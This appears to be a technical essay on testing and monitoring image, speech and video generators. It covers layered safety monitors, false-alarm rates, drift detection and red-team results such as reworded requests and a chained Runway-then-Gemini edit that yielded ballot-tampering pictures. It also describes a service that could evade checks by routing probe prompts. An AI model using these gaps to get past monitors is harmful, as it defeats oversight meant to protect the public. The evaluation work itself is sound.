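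OpenAI reported that neither of the two models behind Images 2.5 crossed the framework's "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity. It did not name the tests or publish the number of questions, the scores or a text model's results on the same questions, so readers can't tell whether the models came close to the thresholds or got almost everything wrong. As a precaution, OpenAI applied the biological safeguards it would use for a model with High capability.

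In April, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by prompting it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and asking a bioweapons expert to check them. The expert found a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI did not test cyber capability then, arguing that an image model can't write and run code.

The September method is easier to repeat on each new version, but the expert review is closer to the harm that OpenAI wants to prevent. The September result doesn't contradict the expert's finding, because a model that fails a written exam might still draw a useful diagram of laboratory equipment.

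The scratchpad may also be less useful in a picture than in text. A text model finishes its reasoning before it answers. An image model that works token by token could do the same if the scratchpad is above the answer, but a diffusion model draws both at once. Whether Images 2.5 works token by token or by diffusion is not public.

### Missing knowledge or poor lettering

A wrong answer in a picture can mean that the model didn't work out the right one, or that it did but drew the text badly. To separate these, a developer can give the model the correct answers and ask it to copy them into pictures. If the two kinds of failure are independent and guessing is negligible,

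test score = share of answers worked out × share of answers drawn correctly

Suppose a model scores 30% on the test. If it copies 95% of the answers correctly, it worked out about 32% of them, so poor lettering barely lowers its score. If it copies only 60% correctly, it worked out about 50%, and the test seriously underestimates it. OpenAI published no copying result for Images 2.5.

Hong and Zhou (2026) ran a similar control in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They asked image models to copy 500 Wikipedia passages, cut to lengths of 64 to 512 words, and measured the errors with text-recognition software. They excluded models that couldn't draw readable text, then gave the others 500 maths problems, 300 questions about a passage and 400 multiple-choice science questions. GPT-5.2 read and graded the pictures.

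| Model | Character errors when copying | Maths | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in text | 0.2% | 93.4% | 87.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 4.9% | 72.8% | 82.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 9.1% | 52.0% | 80.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 26.3% | 1.1% | 82.6% | 98.0% |

The two rows for GPT-Image-1.5 are the most informative, because only the quality setting differs. The model solved about half the maths problems at medium quality but almost none at low quality, so testing only the low setting would greatly underestimate its ability. The science scores hardly changed, perhaps because one legible letter is enough to answer a multiple-choice question.

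An image generator may score below a safety threshold because its lettering is poor. That score can still accurately reflect the current risk, since illegible instructions are little use to anyone. But a later version with better lettering could cross the threshold without having learned any more biology.

Poor lettering doesn't explain all the errors. Hong and Zhou found wrong steps in clearly drawn text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 23.9% of its maths answers wrong, while the grader accepted only 41.9% of its reasoning steps. Grading only the final answer, as OpenAI did, avoids penalising a model for muddled reasoning steps. The copying test also has a weakness, because Wikipedia prose contains few formulas. Copying the test's own answers would be a better control.

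Another control is to have a language model solve the problem before the image model draws. Hu and colleagues did this on GenOlympiad by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The share of tasks that met every hard requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks with a result to calculate, such as choosing dice that add up to a given total, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could therefore draw many of these pictures once another model had done the calculation. On spatial tasks the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so rewriting the prompts did not help there.

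The same effect can make a generator look more capable than it is. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave school maths problems to the video generator Wan 2.5, which lets users switch prompt rewriting off. The last frame showed the right answer 78.4% of the time with rewriting and 0% without it. The rewriting model had solved the problems, and Wan 2.5 only had to display the solutions. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model rewrote the prompts in its tests of Images 2.5.

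A model that generates video with sound can give its answer twice, which provides a further check. Tong and colleagues had Sora 2 write its solution on screen and speak the final answer. On the school maths problems, the spoken answer was right 98.9% of the time and the last frame 75.7%, so grading only the picture would have missed many correct answers. On puzzles about points, lines and shapes, however, the spoken answer was right 28.0% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the last frame and 40.2% for a majority vote over several frames. Some clips of a related puzzle ended in a black screen or colour bars, which would spoil a test that looked only at the last frame.

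## Monitoring generators in use

A test before release covers only the questions the developer chose. Once a generator is in use, people send requests nobody planned for, so the operator (the company that runs the service) has to check its output. Operators of text generators monitor conversations for safety, block some answers and review accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Operators and the customers who depend on the service also need to know when its behaviour has changed.

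### The checks around ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI puts several layers of checks around Images 2.5. In the first, a language model compares each request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives anything, and the system refuses requests that break them. This layer works as it would for a text generator, and refusing early avoids the computation needed to generate the image.

A request that passes goes to the image system, where a safety monitor checks all the text and every picture the user has uploaded. The monitor is a multimodal model trained to reason about the policies and the user's intent. It evaluates text and pictures together. This matters for edits because the same request can be harmless for one picture and harmful for another, as with Grok. If any input breaks the rules, the system stops before generating an image.

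The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This can catch violations that were not apparent from the request, for example when a vague description happens to produce a recognisable real person.

The last layer is a review of conversations and accounts after the fact. For biological risks, human reviewers and reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology search for misuse, using the image monitor's results as part of their evidence. They can notice patterns that no single check would reveal. For example, a diagram of a fermentation tank means little by itself but would be alarming in a series of pictures covering every step of growing a dangerous microbe. OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

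Several layers of checks catch more violations than one, but how many more depends on how often the layers miss the same violations. If the input check and the output check each missed 10% of violations independently, only 1% would pass both. OpenAI uses the same monitor for both checks, so it may miss a forbidden picture for the same reason that it missed the request. In OpenAI's safety test, slightly more than 1% of the prompts written to break the rules led to a forbidden picture. The results combine the blocks from all layers, so outsiders can't tell how much the output check adds.

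OpenAI makes a more specific claim about biological risk. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision on a purpose-built set of images were comparable to those of its similar text systems. If so, this kind of monitoring works about as well on images as on text. But OpenAI gives no figures for either system, nor the size of the image set. Equal precision can also come with very different false-alarm rates if the two test sets contained different shares of violations. If half the test set are violations, a monitor with a recall and precision of 0.9 wrongly flags 10% of the harmless items. If only a tenth are violations, the same scores mean it wrongly flags about 1%.

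OpenAI marks the pictures its system generates so that people can recognise them later. It attaches a record of origin to each file in a standard format called C2PA, and adds an invisible watermark to the picture itself using SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind. If a harmful picture turns up on a social network, these marks can show that it came from OpenAI's system and that all of the system's safeguards failed to block it.

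### False alarms at 3 billion images a week

Even an accurate monitor makes a great many mistakes when it checks 3 billion images a week, the number that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT and its image models together. OpenAI doesn't publish the monitor's error rates or the share of images that break its rules. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is a violation, and that the monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless images. The weekly totals would be:

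| | Violations | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300,000 | 2,999,700,000 |
| Blocked | 285,000 | about 15 million |
| Shown to users | 15,000 | about 2.985 billion |

Fewer than 2% of the blocked images would be violations. To make half of the blocks correct at the same recall, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500. Checking every blocked image by hand would be too expensive, because at ten seconds per image it would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

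A common remedy is to have a slower, more accurate model check only the flagged images. Suppose this second model recognises 95% of the flagged violations and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged harmless images. The system would then block about 271,000 violations and 150,000 harmless images, so 64% of its blocks would be correct. But missed violations would nearly double, from 15,000 to about 29,000. An operator might accept that for mild violence but not for sexual images of children, so each kind of violation needs its own cutoff.

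The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how often people break the rules. If violations doubled to 1 in 5,000, the single monitor's blocks would rise by less than 2%, because nearly all blocks are false alarms. A viral prompt that triggered false alarms could easily cause a larger rise. To track the true rate, the operator needs human labels for a random sample of the flagged and unflagged images.

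All of this arithmetic also applies to text, but the cost of a mistake differs because an operator that wrongly blocks a finished picture has already paid to generate it.

### Speech and video

An operator can hold back an image until it has been checked, because the user is already waiting for it to be generated. Delaying speech makes a conversation awkward, so a speech monitor has to work while the listener hears the voice, as OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4o did. If the monitor needs two seconds of sound to recognise a wrong voice, the operator must either delay all speech by two seconds or let the listener hear the first two seconds of each fault. A monitor that decides after half a second avoids most of that delay, but it will probably make more mistakes because it has less sound to judge.

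Repeated checks produce more false alarms. Checking five minutes of speech every two seconds takes 150 checks. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly interrupt 14% of such conversations. In practice, a monitor that tends to misjudge one preset voice will probably do so throughout a conversation. False alarms would then affect fewer conversations, but users who chose that voice would be interrupted repeatedly.

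An operator can transcribe generated speech and use its existing text monitor to check the transcript for forbidden words, but it needs a second monitor that works on the audio to detect voice imitation, a threatening tone or an unwanted sound effect.

The operator can wait until a video clip is finished before checking it, but checking every frame takes a lot of computation. A monitor that checks one frame per second has a 50% chance of sampling a frame from a forbidden scene that lasts half a second. Checking more frames raises the chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless frames and the errors were independent, it would block 5% of harmless ten-second clips after checking ten frames, and 70% after checking all 240. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the errors would tend to occur together and the 70% figure would be much lower in practice. A developer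 has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole clips, because the rate for single frames doesn't determine it.

Single frames also leave out the soundtrack and anything that depends on movement, such as a threatening gesture. The operator can check the sound separately and give a multimodal model short runs of consecutive frames, taken at regular intervals and wherever the scene changes.

### Models that anyone can download

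All these checks require an operator between the user and the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave out all of them, and nobody else sees the requests or the pictures.

A test by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, suggests what some of these models will do without such checks. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download, also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model in the browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics identified the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on 25 June. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain instruction to undress them, without any tricks to get around safeguards. Seven of the top nine models complied.

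Nine models and one instruction are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the models were among the most prominent editing models on the site. The test also didn't cover copies that people download and run privately. These would probably comply too, because they have the same weights and no operator to add a check.

Hugging Face could monitor the Spaces, because they run on its site. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* quotes the lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, as saying that the company left safeguards to the developers, most of whom added none. AI Forensics recommended that the company filter prompts and scan the generated images.

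To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also set up Spaces that recorded requests without generating anything. In seven days, the Spaces received more than 1,000 prompts and uploads, 73% of them sexual. About 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (roughly 50) involved apparent minors. People who run models privately may ask for different things, and nobody can count their requests this way.

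For downloadable models, testing the model can partly replace monitoring its outputs. In August, AI Forensics reported building a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han et al., 2026) measured unsafe generation in open image models and found some that seemed harmless until tested systematically. The researchers reported high-risk cases to Hugging Face. A site can remove a model that fails such a test, but it can't recall copies already downloaded or stop people from retraining a model that passed.

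### Habits and changing requests

Harmless habits, such as a colour cast, need a different kind of monitoring because there is nothing to block. An operator can compute the average colour of a random sample of pictures each day and look for a trend.

But the average colour of a week's pictures also depends on what people ask for. When OpenAI launched Images 2.5, it promoted a viral prompt that turns users into 1980s versions of themselves, with an example full of neon light. If enough people tried it, the average would change even though the model had not. The operator should therefore also send a fixed set of prompts every day. If the average changes only in users' pictures, the cause is probably their requests. If it also changes in the pictures from the fixed prompts, the cause is probably the model or the software around it.

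Customers can also use fixed prompts, since the operator may not announce a change to the model. A company that makes product photographs with somebody else's model, for example, wants to know if its pictures are about to look different.

### When a model's name stays the same

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name of a hosted model doesn't identify a fixed system. The operator can change the weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings and hardware behind the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested it that month could not know whether the results still applied. It is also unclear which version of Grok made the sexualised images and which version replaced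 it.

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how often the system behind a model name changes. OpenAI's API returned some answers with a code that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration that produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names, using the same prompt, account, settings and seed each time. Each name had between 37 and 223 different codes, even the names with a date in them, which customers choose because they expect a fixed version. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers.

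These numbers don't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on, and a move to another server might change it without affecting the answers. The study also covers only text models. However, the code is useless to customers as an alarm if it changes all the time, and OpenAI has since deprecated it.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger alternative called attestation. The operator runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each output together with a record of the model's weights and settings. Any change to them would produce a different record. The method should work for pictures and sound as well as text, because it doesn't depend on the content of the output. But the operator has to cooperate, and at commercial scale the method would need hardware support and a lot of engineering. It would also need a system for managing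 the signing keys, which they say doesn't yet exist for AI systems.

Without it, customers have to infer changes from the outputs. Sometimes this is easy. In the developer forum thread *Image API returning tiled B&W results*, a user reported that GPT Image 1, GPT Image 1.5 and ChatGPT were all returning tiled black-and-white pictures. Because several models failed in the same way at the same time, the fault was probably in something they shared. A slight change in lighting or style is much harder to recognise, so customers need a statistical test to detect it.

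### A statistical test for text services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for text. The customer sends the same prompts many times to a reference model and to the service in question, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which has the same form as the Kernel Inception Distance for pictures:

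MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all pairs. The kernel function k measures how similar two answers are. If the service behaves like the reference, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero.

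Suppose a customer asks two image generators, the reference and the service, for a car, and k is 1 if two cars have the same colour and 0 if they don't. The reference makes half of its cars red and half blue, so two of its cars match half the time. The service makes only red cars, so two of its cars always match, and one of its cars matches one of the reference's half the time. MMD² is then 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the service also made half of its cars red and half blue, MMD² would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

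With small samples, MMD² won't be exactly zero even if the generator hasn't changed. A permutation test determines how large it can be by chance. The program mixes the two sets of outputs, divides them at random into two new sets and computes MMD² again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 values are at least as large as the original, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

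For text, Gao and colleagues used a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They tried it on changes they made themselves, such as adding a hidden watermark or storing the weights at lower precision to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in precision. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that a customer doesn't need to guess which task an update will affect.

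The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, and flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from another company. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that the company had no part in the work.

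A flag means the outputs differ, but they may not be worse. On coding problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy.

### The same test for pictures and sound

Gao and colleagues leave image generators to future work, but most of the method carries over. The formula and the permutation test work for any kind of output, and only the kernel has to change. Comparing pictures position by position would fail, because two pictures of the same dog have different pixels if the dog has moved slightly to the left. A kernel on embeddings avoids this:

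k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two pictures, and σ sets how far apart they must be to count as different. The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows.

As with FID, the test can detect only changes that the embedding captures, so the customer could run a second test on the pictures' average colours to catch a new yellow cast. Running two tests makes a false alarm more likely, and the simplest correction is to halve the false-alarm rate allowed for each. For a voice, one test could use speaker embeddings and another features such as pitch and speed. For video, the embedding has to represent movement as well as single frames.

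The reference is harder to obtain for pictures. Gao and colleagues could compare the Llama services with weights that Meta had published, but nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of its image models. A customer can save outputs on the first day and use them as the reference later. The customer should also save any revised prompts, and count refused requests separately because a refusal produces no picture to compare.

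Repeated tests need a strict cutoff. A customer who tests every week with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, but detecting a small change then takes more pictures. Testing also costs more than it does for text. A test with 25 prompts and ten outputs per prompt would cost $12.50 if a picture cost five cents, or $250 if a video clip cost a dollar.

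### A prompt that one model misreads

A customer who suspects that a service is secretly using a cheaper model can check with fewer outputs. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for a prompt that only the genuine model gets wrong. It starts with an ordinary prompt, such as "A photo of a cat", and adds five characters to the end. It sends the result to the genuine model and uses CLIP to measure how well the pictures match the original prompt. It then keeps changing the characters to make the match worse. In one example, the genuine model drew an excavator while other models still drew cats.

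A trick that works on one image generator often works on others too, and then it can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers therefore also reward the program for finding characters whose effect depends strongly on how they are combined. In their experiments, such combinations were less likely to work on other models. The search took an average of 122 to 283 queries, depending on the model.

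To check a service, the customer sends it the finished prompt and computes the CLIP scores of the pictures it returns. The service passes if the average score is within three standard deviations of the genuine model's average. The table compares the share of correct decisions with that of the best earlier method for fooling image generators.

| Genuine model | VerifyPrompt | Best earlier method |
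|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.1% | 75.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 | 98.2% | 80.2% |
| DALL-E 3 | 92.4% | 75.3% |

The 98.2% figure for Hunyuan-DiT is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.8% and 87.6% for the same method and model. An F1 score combines precision and recall and must lie between them, but the one reported with the 98.2% is higher than both. For the other three models, the paper's figures agree to within about 3 points, so an accuracy of around 90% seems a fair summary.

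Guo and colleagues also checked whether live services ran the models they claimed to offer. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Hunyuan-DiT on Hugging Face matched the official versions in all ten trials. DALL-E 3, accessed through a reseller's interface, matched in nine of ten trials by the stricter of two measures and in all ten by the other. Because they found no substitution, these checks can't show how well the method would detect a dishonest service.

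The method is less suited to detecting an update. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 themselves, the method distinguished the new version from the original 72.6% of the time after 3,000 training steps and 93.3% after 10,000. Light retraining, a likely kind of unannounced change, is therefore the easiest to miss. A dishonest service could also recognise the odd prompts and send only those to the genuine model. In a small test, a simple filter for unlikely text correctly classified 19 of 20 prompts as ordinary or suspicious.

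### Three image services over 18 weeks

Fixed prompts can also reveal changes in what a service refuses. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) used 400 prompts for photographs, based on 200 headlines about eight American politicians. The researchers sent every prompt weekly to services from OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, from early August to the end of November 2024.

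Over the whole period, OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. OpenAI and Stability AI had similar averages, but their weekly rates were very different. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64%, 85 times the previous week's. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the election, though the researchers found no clear change in the company's stated policy. Someone who tested the service in mid-October would have called it permissive, but would have reached the opposite conclusion a week later.

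OpenAI's block rate generally stayed between 15% and 20%. With 400 prompts, a rate of 17% would typically move by up to 2 points by chance, so these movements are weak evidence of any change. But the prompts that OpenAI blocked kept changing. Of those it blocked at least once, about 82% were blocked in fewer than half of the weeks. Across all three services, only three prompts were blocked every time.

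One possible reason is that OpenAI automatically rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, and customers could not switch this off. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. The researchers also prepared two wordings of every request. When OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI.

The researchers sent each prompt only once a week, so they can't tell whether a different decision reflects a change in OpenAI's system or the normal variation between attempts. Sending some of the prompts ten times on the same day would help. If the service blocks a prompt in three of ten attempts on Monday, a block the following Monday doesn't show that the system has changed.

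## Comparing versions and rival models

Fixed prompts and statistical tests can show that a service has changed. A developer about to release a new version, or a company choosing between rival generators, also needs to know how the outputs differ. Some questions are known in advance, such as how often each version breaks a safety rule or gives its pictures a yellow cast. Text developers have good methods for these, and the methods work on any kind of output once a detector with known error rates has turned each item into a number or a yes-or-no answer.

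### Pairing the prompts

A beach at noon makes a bluer picture than a candlelit room, whichever model draws it. If two versions receive different prompts, this variation can hide a small difference between them. Developers therefore send both versions the same prompts and compare the results one prompt at a time. The gain in precision comes from the last term of this formula, where A and B are the measurements from the two versions:

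variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose the average blue level has a standard deviation of 20 in both versions and a correlation of 0.8 between pictures made from the same prompt. The differences within pairs then have a standard deviation of about 13, compared with 28 for differences between pictures made from unrelated prompts. The paired test therefore needs a fifth as many prompts for the same precision.

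With two versions of one diffusion model, reusing the seed can raise the correlation further. This doesn't work with models from different families. A seed only starts a sequence of random numbers, which each program uses differently. One diffusion model may arrange the numbers in a small grid and another in a large one, while an autoregressive model uses them to pick codes. Even if two separately trained models received identical noise, a patch that becomes a tree in one picture could become a cloud in the other. Giving both models seed 42 is therefore no better than giving them seeds 42 and 43. The developer should still pair the prompts, and generate several pictures per prompt to average out random variation.

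For yes-or-no results, such as whether a picture breaks a rule, developers can use a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts to two versions of an image generator, with these results:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 5 | 12 |
| Old version passes | 5 | 978 |

The old version failed on 17 prompts (1.7%) and the new one on 10 (1.0%). McNemar's test ignores the 983 prompts on which both versions had the same result, because they contain no evidence about which version is better. That leaves 17 prompts. If the versions were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to fail only on the old version as only on the new one, like the toss of a coin. The exact p-value is the chance that 17 tosses would split 12 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction:

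p = 2 × [C(17, 0) + C(17, 1) + … + C(17, 5)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

Here C(17, k) is the number of ways in which k of the 17 tosses can come up heads. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the developer can't conclude that the new version is safer. Nor can the developer conclude that the two are equally safe, because the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.1. With twice as many prompts and the same proportions, p would be about 0.02.

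The totals alone don't determine the p-value, so readers who see only the two failure rates can't repeat the test. Suppose the versions again failed on 17 and 10 prompts, but all 10 of the new version's failures were among the old version's 17. Then seven prompts failed only on the old version and none only on the new one, so p = 2 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.016.

### OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 and 2.5

OpenAI used the exact McNemar test to compare ChatGPT Images 2.0 with Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5. It tested each system on prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures, with all safeguards on, and labelled the results automatically.

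| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Neither fall in the last column is statistically significant, but the changes in the other two columns are significant for both models. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that the new models turn a provocative prompt into an acceptable picture slightly more often and the safeguards have less to block.

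The fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, if real, is a reduction of one third. If the two systems failed independently, OpenAI would need about 7,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. It doesn't publish the number it used, and some topics evidently had very few. All the percentages for extremism fit a set of 39 prompts, in which case the drop in unsafe pictures from 2.56% to zero is a single picture.

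OpenAI compared three outcomes for each of the two new models, overall and on nine topics, which makes 60 tests. It marked 12 differences as significant, without adjusting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the 12 are probably real, but a single significant result on one topic is weak evidence. The 12 are also six changes counted twice, because a rise in safe pictures almost always appears as a fall in blocked ones.

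These results describe whole systems, and OpenAI had also retrained its safety monitor, so the table can't show how much of any change came from the image models. The failure rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. A crude fake and a convincing one each count as one unsafe picture, although OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, make deepfakes more convincing.

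White Circle, which tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that newer image models from OpenAI and Google failed its tests more often than their predecessors.

### How tests of the same models can disagree

Two valid tests can rank the same versions in opposite orders. A fixed test set uses the same prompts for every version, so the results are easy to compare. In a searching test, a person or program keeps changing a request until the model generates the requested content.

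Suppose an old version produces a forbidden picture for 2% of harmful requests, however the tester words them, and never for the rest. In the new version, each wording of any harmful request independently has a 1% chance of producing one. On a fixed set with one wording per request, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. But if a tester tries 50 wordings of each request, the old version still produces forbidden pictures for only 2% of requests, while the new version does so for about 40%, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40. The fixed set is a better guide to what happens when people try once, while testing many wordings is a better guide to what a determined person can get.

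A developer can also make a fixed set of prompts too easy by adjusting the safeguards until those prompts fail. Tests that search for successful prompts can unfairly favor the new version too, if a tester collects prompts that defeated the old version and then tries them on the new one. Prompts enter the collection only after they have worked, so if each works 20% of the time, even an unchanged model's failure rate would appear to fall from 100% to 20%. A fair comparison repeats the whole search on each version, with the same number of attempts.

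The choice of prompts can matter far more than the choice of version. Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, an organisation that checks the reliability of news and online content, asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for compromising pictures of 20 named candidates in the American midterm elections and received 16. In OpenAI's own test, both new models produced unsafe pictures for less than 1% of the political prompts. The share was about 1.6% in the category that includes compromising pictures of real people.

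Twenty requests is a small sample, but 16 successes imply a true rate of at least 56% for requests like these, so chance can't explain the gap. The gap must come from the wording, from changes to the system between the tests, or from what each organisation counts as a violation.

### Election images in the spring and in October

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested chatbots and generators with false claims about elections. It repeated the image requests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of the companies behind six generators had made real improvements.

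*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how three chatbots changed between tests. ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first tests, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI refused in April to draw a fake executive order on postal voting, but drew one in October, with some garbled text. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. A simple count of refusals would show the change in Meta AI but not the other two.

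Partial compliance is also hard to score. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, the generator Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. Ahmed's team uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, which it did. A tester who judged only Runway's picture would probably call it safe.

The choice of setting also affects the results. In the first round, a slower, more deliberate version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake government memo, offered one watermarked as fictional instead, and would not remove the watermark. The fast version removed the watermark when asked. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slow one refused outright. Someone who tested the slow version in spring and the fast one in October could have concluded that ChatGPT had become more permissive.

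The improvement in ChatGPT may have come from a rule rather than a new image model. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI says ChatGPT now produces stylised illustrations when users request pictures of election interference or pictures that may discourage voting. Tom's Guide dates the post to May, while Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* attributes the rule to an update of 20 October. A rule about scenes of interference wouldn't necessarily cover a compromising photo of a candidate, so NewsGuard's result doesn't contradict the Brennan Center's.

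Clubic also reports that journalists found ChatGPT applied the rule unevenly. When they asked for riot police blocking a French polling station, it drew them only as a cartoon, even when the journalists insisted on realism. When they asked for a French election official stuffing a ballot box, it drew a cartoon first and a realistic picture when asked again. A test that sends each prompt once would miss the realistic picture, so a tester would have to follow every cartoon with the same second message.

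### Safety and bias in Stable Diffusion

An update can improve one feature and make another worse. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, from late 2022, and XL, from July 2023. These models are old, but their weights are public, so the researchers could run all three under the same conditions.

To compare the safety of three versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers used 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures and generated ten pictures per prompt with each version. A classifier labelled an average of 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5 as unsafe, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. The developers had trained 1.5 on unfiltered data and removed some adult material before training 2.1, but they didn't disclose what they did for XL. Most of the improvement was in sexual pictures. When two of the researchers looked at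 violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures, they found about the same amount of unsafe content from every version.

For bias, the researchers generated 50 pictures for each of ten occupations and measured how far the mix of genders was from even:

deviation = (|share of men − 0.5| + |share of women − 0.5|) / 2

The result is 0 for an even mix and 0.5 when everyone has the same gender. The average over the ten occupations rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in 2.1 and 0.490 in XL. Version 1.5 generated people of only one gender for two of the occupations, and XL did so for eight.

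Cooks account for about 60% of that rise. Version 1.5 drew them as men 55% of the time, and XL drew them as men every time. Without cooks, the average would have risen from 0.458 to 0.489. With prompts for traits, such as "attractive person", the deviation fell from 0.391 to 0.357 and then rose to 0.411. The figures are clear evidence that bias persisted, but weaker evidence that it grew steadily.

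The same measure for race was nearly level for the occupations, at 0.162, 0.185 and 0.166, but the most common group among taxi drivers changed from white in version 1.5 (30% of pictures) to Asian in XL (68%). A developer should therefore compare each prompt separately as well as the average. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels, because two classifiers agreed on race for only 56% of the pictures, compared with 92% for gender, and people had to decide the rest.

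Wu and colleagues also tested programs that recognise fake images. In another case of evaluator drift, one trained on pictures from version 1.5 identified 98.4% of that version's pictures as fake but only 36.7% of XL's.

In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion, finding that general-purpose models became less biased between August 2022 and December 2024. But they measured bias differently, by how often models leave out requested objects or add unrequested ones, such as a tree behind an apple. A model could improve on this measure and still draw every cook as a man.

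### Faster variants and their defaults

Developers often replace a generator with a faster variant that needs fewer steps to make a picture. They want the same behaviour at lower cost, but the defaults can change even if each picture looks fine. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this change for 14 pairs of a slow generator and its faster replacement.

They used 48 objects and four ways of phrasing the request, which gave 192 prompts, and generated 64 pictures per prompt with each model. Where they could, they used the same seeds for both. A multimodal model then sorted each object into one of 11 colours. The difference between the two sets of colours is the total variation distance:

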